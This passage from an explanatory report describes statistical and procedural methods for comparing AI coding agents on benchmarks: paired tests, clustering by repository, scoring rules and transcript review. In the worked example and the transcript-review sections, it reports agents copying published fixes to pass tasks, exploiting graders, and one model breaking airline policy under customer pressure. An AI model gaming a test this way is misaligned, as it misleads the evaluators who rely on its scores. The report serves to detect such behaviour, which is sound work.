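DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4 percent in the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points with one trial per task, 1.6 with ten and 1.5 with an unlimited number. After ten trials, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. With one trial per task, about half of the variance is between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this share, called the intraclass correlation, as a measure of how stable an evaluation is.

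Published error bars often leave out either variation between reruns or variation between tasks. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals that cover only variation between reruns. Such intervals suit a claim about the benchmark's own tasks but are too narrow for a claim about command-line skill in general. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

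Tasks from the same code repository also tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 tasks from 12 repositories carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for this clustering. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses a simpler check, averaging the results within each repository and counting the repositories in which each side did better.

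This clustering matters when evaluators run only part of a benchmark to save money. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that running 75 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified left too many comparisons between agents unresolved. Running 90 percent, which covered more repositories, met the study's target.

### A paired test

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task usually lowers both scores, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out of the difference. In this invented example, agents A and B each make one attempt at 500 tasks:

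| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 325 | 40 |
| A fails | 25 | 110 |

A scores 73 percent and B scores 70. The 435 tasks on which they agree say nothing about which is better, so A's 3-point lead comes entirely from the 40 tasks that only A solved and the 25 that only B solved. The standard error of the lead is

√(40 + 25 − (40 − 25)² / 500) / 500 = 1.6 points

If an evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as independent, the standard error would be

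√((0.73 × 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 500) = 2.9 points

Without pairing, the evaluator would need about three times as many tasks to get the same precision.

Even the paired result is inconclusive, because the 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, which includes zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired passes and failures. The test calculates how often a fair coin would split the 65 disagreements at least as unevenly as 40 to 25, which is about 8 percent of the time.

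*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, compares the scaffolds SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent using the same model. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, one scaffold solved 16 tasks that the other failed, and the other solved 7 that the first failed. This 3-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, or 0.40 after correcting for the survey's 12 comparisons). On a smaller benchmark of 80 tasks, the corresponding counts were 17 and 3, and the gap remained significant after the correction.

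With several trials per task, the evaluator can calculate each agent's pass rate on every task, subtract one agent's rate from the other's, and find the standard error of the average difference. This method is especially effective when the agents are similar. Wang uses SWE-bench Verified to compare checkpoints (versions saved during training) from two training runs that began from the same model. With one checkpoint from each run, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints from each run raised it to 3.5.

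### What statistics cannot correct

None of these methods removes a systematic difference between the set-ups. If a slower machine lowers agent B's score by 2 points, running both agents ten times keeps that difference and makes it look more reliable. On HAL's airline tasks, more trials would have made the false 13-point gap look more certain, because the same fault would have left many of the new trials ungraded.

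Similar pass rates can also hide a mismatch between setups. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes a local copy of a coding competition's evaluation harness. At first, the local software labelled tool results incorrectly in the prompts because the model's name contained "gemma4". The scores did not reveal the error, since the agent solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two local runs, compared with 4 and 4 in the competition's own environment. Nguyen found it by comparing the prompts' token counts.

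Nguyen later measured the effect of four such prompt differences in 4,620 trials. The largest estimated effect was a drop of 2.1 points, with a confidence interval from −4.4 to +0.4. The differences may be harmless, but the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as many gaps on a leaderboard.

### The steps of a matched comparison

The following procedure combines these statistical methods with the controls for each part of the evaluation:

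1. State the claim. Decide whether it concerns the model, the scaffold or the whole agent, and how large a lead would matter.
2. Keep every other factor the same for both sides, or vary it on purpose. To separate the model from the scaffold, run each model in each scaffold.
3. Run the reference solutions and an agent that does nothing through the grader. Repair or remove the tasks that it gets wrong.
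4. Write down how crashes, timeouts and refusals will count, how many trials each agent will get and what result would confirm the claim.
5. Run both agents on the same infrastructure in one mixed queue, so that a slow hour affects them equally.
6. Grade all the work with one version of the grader.
7. Read transcripts from both agents, including passes and failures, with the same instructions.
8. Repeat the comparison under changed conditions, such as a longer time limit or new tasks.

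### Rules for crashes, timeouts and refusals

Evaluators seldom report how they count trials that don't end normally. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped trials next to the score. Most dropped such trials without showing a count, and others silently included them in the score.

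The researchers also recalculated scores from saved outputs and changed only the reporting rule, which covers choices such as the grader and the definition of success. On MLE-bench, the pass rate was 34.2 percent under one definition of success and 13.3 percent under another. On tau-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Artificial Analysis publishes its rules for running and scoring agents in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Each agent gets three attempts per task, and an attempt scores zero if it crashes, runs out of time or ends in a safety refusal. The company reruns an attempt up to ten times if the model's provider blocks it on safety grounds, but not if the model itself refuses. If the agent switches to another model after a refusal, the attempt counts as usual, so part of an agent's score may come from a different model. Other rules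 would also be reasonable. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of blocked attempts, so readers can calculate the most that refusals could have lowered an agent's score.

Evaluators should choose the rules before they see any results. Nguyen simulated tests of a new agent that was no better than the old one. Under a strict rule, the simulated evaluators wrongly approved the new agent in fewer than 2 percent of simulations. When they dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, they approved it under the same rule in 32 percent of simulations with a small set of tasks and 41 percent with a larger one.

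### Testing a claimed 5-point lead

Suppose a company says its new agent beats its old one, 70 percent to 65 percent, on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The new agent attempted each task once last week, with a two-hour limit. The old agent's score comes from a report in March, when the limit was one hour.

The company wants to know whether its customers should upgrade, so it compares whole agents, with each model running in its own scaffold. Before running either agent, the evaluators find that the grader rejects the reference solution on 12 tasks and passes an agent that does nothing on 8 others. They remove all 20 tasks. They also decide to rerun a trial once if a machine fails, to count all other unfinished trials as failures, and to count a pass as a failure if the agent copied a published solution.

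They then run both agents on the remaining 480 tasks with the one-hour limit and grade all the work with the same code. The new agent passes 331 tasks and the old one 316, a lead of 3.1 percentage points. The transcripts show that the new agent copied a published fix in 5 of its passes and the old agent in 2. The evaluators count these as failures, which leaves the new agent with 326 solved tasks and the old one with 314.

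The lead is now 2.5 points. The new agent alone solved 38 tasks and the old agent alone solved 26, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a confidence interval from −0.8 to 5.8. This result is compatible with both the company's claim and no improvement.

The evaluators can narrow the interval by running more trials. If four-fifths of the variance in the lead comes from differences between repeated runs, running each agent five times per task reduces the standard error to about 1.0 point. If the lead stays at 2.5 points, the interval then runs from 0.5 to 4.5. The new agent is probably better on tasks of this kind, but by less than the company said.

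Finally, the evaluators repeat the test with a two-hour limit, and the new agent's lead shrinks to half a point. Most of its advantage under the one-hour limit therefore came from speed, as did most of Codex CLI's advantage over Terminus 2. Customers who need quick results may still want to upgrade.

### Leads that disappeared on new tasks

Nguyen followed a similar procedure with real agents, all built on a small Gemma 4 model. Before testing them, Nguyen ran the grader on the reference solution and an empty patch for each of 580 tasks. Every reference solution passed. One empty patch also passed, so Nguyen removed that task.

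Nguyen then compared several changed versions with an unchanged baseline on 48 tasks, in three rounds. The best versions from the three rounds led the baseline by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. Nguyen tested each of these once more, on tasks outside the first 48. To pass, a version had to lead by at least 3.45 points, with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025 in a test that allowed for clustering by repository. Nguyen also set conditions such as a limit on extra running time. The changed version and the baseline ran in the same queue.

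On the new tasks, the first two versions scored 0.35 and 0.39 points below the baseline. The third scored 4.10 points above it, but its p-value was 0.04, so Nguyen recorded its improvement as "not confirmed". The change may still have had an effect, because Nguyen had estimated in advance that a test of this size would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time.

The third version led by 2.9 standard deviations when only variation between reruns is counted, so it would very probably lead again on the same 128 tasks. But much of its gain came from a few repositories, so the evidence that it would also lead on code from other projects is weaker.

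The unchanged baseline ran on those 128 tasks in two separate sessions, and its score differed by 1.17 points between them. Comparing an agent with itself is called a null test, and a large gap would point to a fault in the set-up. Kaplan (2026) combined null tests with positive controls, which are changes with a known effect that the test ought to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts Kaplan's method. Across eight runs, Nguyen's baseline failed 83 of the 128 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35.

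### What transcript review adds

A pass rate can't show whether an agent solved a task, copied the answer or failed because the task was broken. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators have to read transcripts to find out. They tested this on tau-bench's airline tasks with 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Two judging models read the transcripts, and the researchers checked each task themselves.

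The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they excluded these tasks, the models' average pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The average on the excluded tasks was therefore below 2 percent.

This review could find only faults that lower scores, because the researchers started with tasks that almost no agent had solved and told the judging models to consider only failed trials. Agents that do too little may still pass the remaining tasks, a known weakness of this benchmark. Artificial Analysis instead reviews only the passing attempts on Terminal-Bench, which can catch copied answers but not correct work that the grader rejected.

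Reading only one agent's transcripts can create a false difference. If reviewers look for copied answers in agent A's passes but not in B's, A's score can only fall. A practical compromise is to read every pair of trials where the agents' results differ (64 pairs in the invented example) and a random sample of the others. Hiding the agents' names from the reviewers removes another source of bias.

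Judging models make this affordable, but they make many errors. The table compares three reviews of the tau-bench tasks with the researchers' own list of 25 faulty ones:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also on the researchers' list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| A team at Amazon, working by hand | 24 | 20 | 5 |

The two models missed little, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were wrong by this standard. Their flags are therefore more useful for choosing what people should read than for changing scores directly. The standard is uncertain too, because the two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

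Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write its instructions. They also recommend counting each behaviour separately in passed and failed trials. Cheating that occurs only in failed trials, for example, hasn't raised the score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is a more detailed guide. It begins by defining the purpose of the review and uses Cybench as its example.

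Kirgis and colleagues argue that even well-designed benchmarks need transcript review, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. The repeated discovery of new exploits in repaired graders supports them. Transcript review can also reveal differences that outcome scores miss and that matter to a company choosing a model. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed it.

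Cost is a more serious problem, because a transcript can contain a million tokens and a judge may have to read it several times. Kirgis and colleagues believe that closely reading a few transcripts is worth more than additional runs. That is plausible when the question is whether the benchmark works, since no number of extra runs would have exposed the ambiguous instructions, but less plausible when the set-up is sound and the question is whether a 2-point lead is due to chance.

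### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can check few of these steps from published papers. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

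They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or programming tests. Each field received 0 for no disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full disclosure:

| What the paper discloses | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
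| Model and its settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold field doesn't explain the gap, because the agent papers' mean would be 0.36 without it. The agent papers fall furthest short in reporting cost, which none of them disclosed, and in identifying the benchmark version, tasks and grader. None recorded the test environment by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from a container's contents. Some gave a tag instead, but a maintainer can later attach the same tag to a different container.

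One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and several scores were judgement calls. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor worked from the abstract and the code repository because the full text didn't load properly. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, and later papers that report results on them may disclose more or less. A low score means that a reader can't reconstruct what the researchers ran, not that the evaluation was poor.

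### What to publish

Someone who wants to check a comparison or repeat it needs:

- the claim, the rule for confirming it and the number of agent versions that the developers tried,
- the benchmark version, with a list of excluded tasks and the reasons,
- the exact model, the date of the run, the reasoning and sampling settings, and the scaffold's version, prompts and tools,
- the environment's digest, the hardware, the network access and the limits on time, steps and tokens,
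- the grader's version and its results on reference solutions and a do-nothing agent,
- the result and cost of every trial, with counts of crashes, timeouts and refusals,
- the number of tasks that only one agent solved, and the lead with its confidence interval,
- the transcripts, the instructions for reviewing them and the reviewers' error rate.

Ganhotra would make such disclosure a condition of publishing scores, under the motto "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra's version puts more weight on the benchmark itself, including the results of manual reviews and any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state. The reason is that companies use the scores to make decisions. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. A manager who sees "70 percent" in a sales presentation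 may reorganise a team around the product without learning that some of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, which Anthropic and Cursor have also used in product announcements.

Much of the record takes little work to produce. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote an addition of about 30 lines for each of two open-source agent projects to save settings and costs to a file at the end of each run. Running the controls and repeated trials costs more, and a small research group may have to test fewer agents to afford them.

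Transcripts are the hardest part to publish because they can contain private data, trade secrets and benchmark answers that later models might learn in training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Masters and colleagues propose that each publication state whether its transcripts are complete, redacted or available only on request, and what the developers left out. Published transcripts, such as the HAL transcripts that Kapoor and colleagues released, make outside audits possible.

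Benchmarks with private tasks can still publish some evidence about how their results were produced. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks of one of its three coding benchmarks secret but discloses the number of tasks, the judging model, the scoring rules and the share of attempts that had a pass revoked for cheating. These disclosures provide weaker evidence than an open benchmark with published transcripts. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to share what they find in transcripts, which they can do even when the tasks have to stay private.

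Leaderboard operators can start reporting run details before there is a common standard. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that operators accept a file of these details with each submission and show next to the score which fields are complete. Developers who can't release everything could still take part, and readers would see what was missing.
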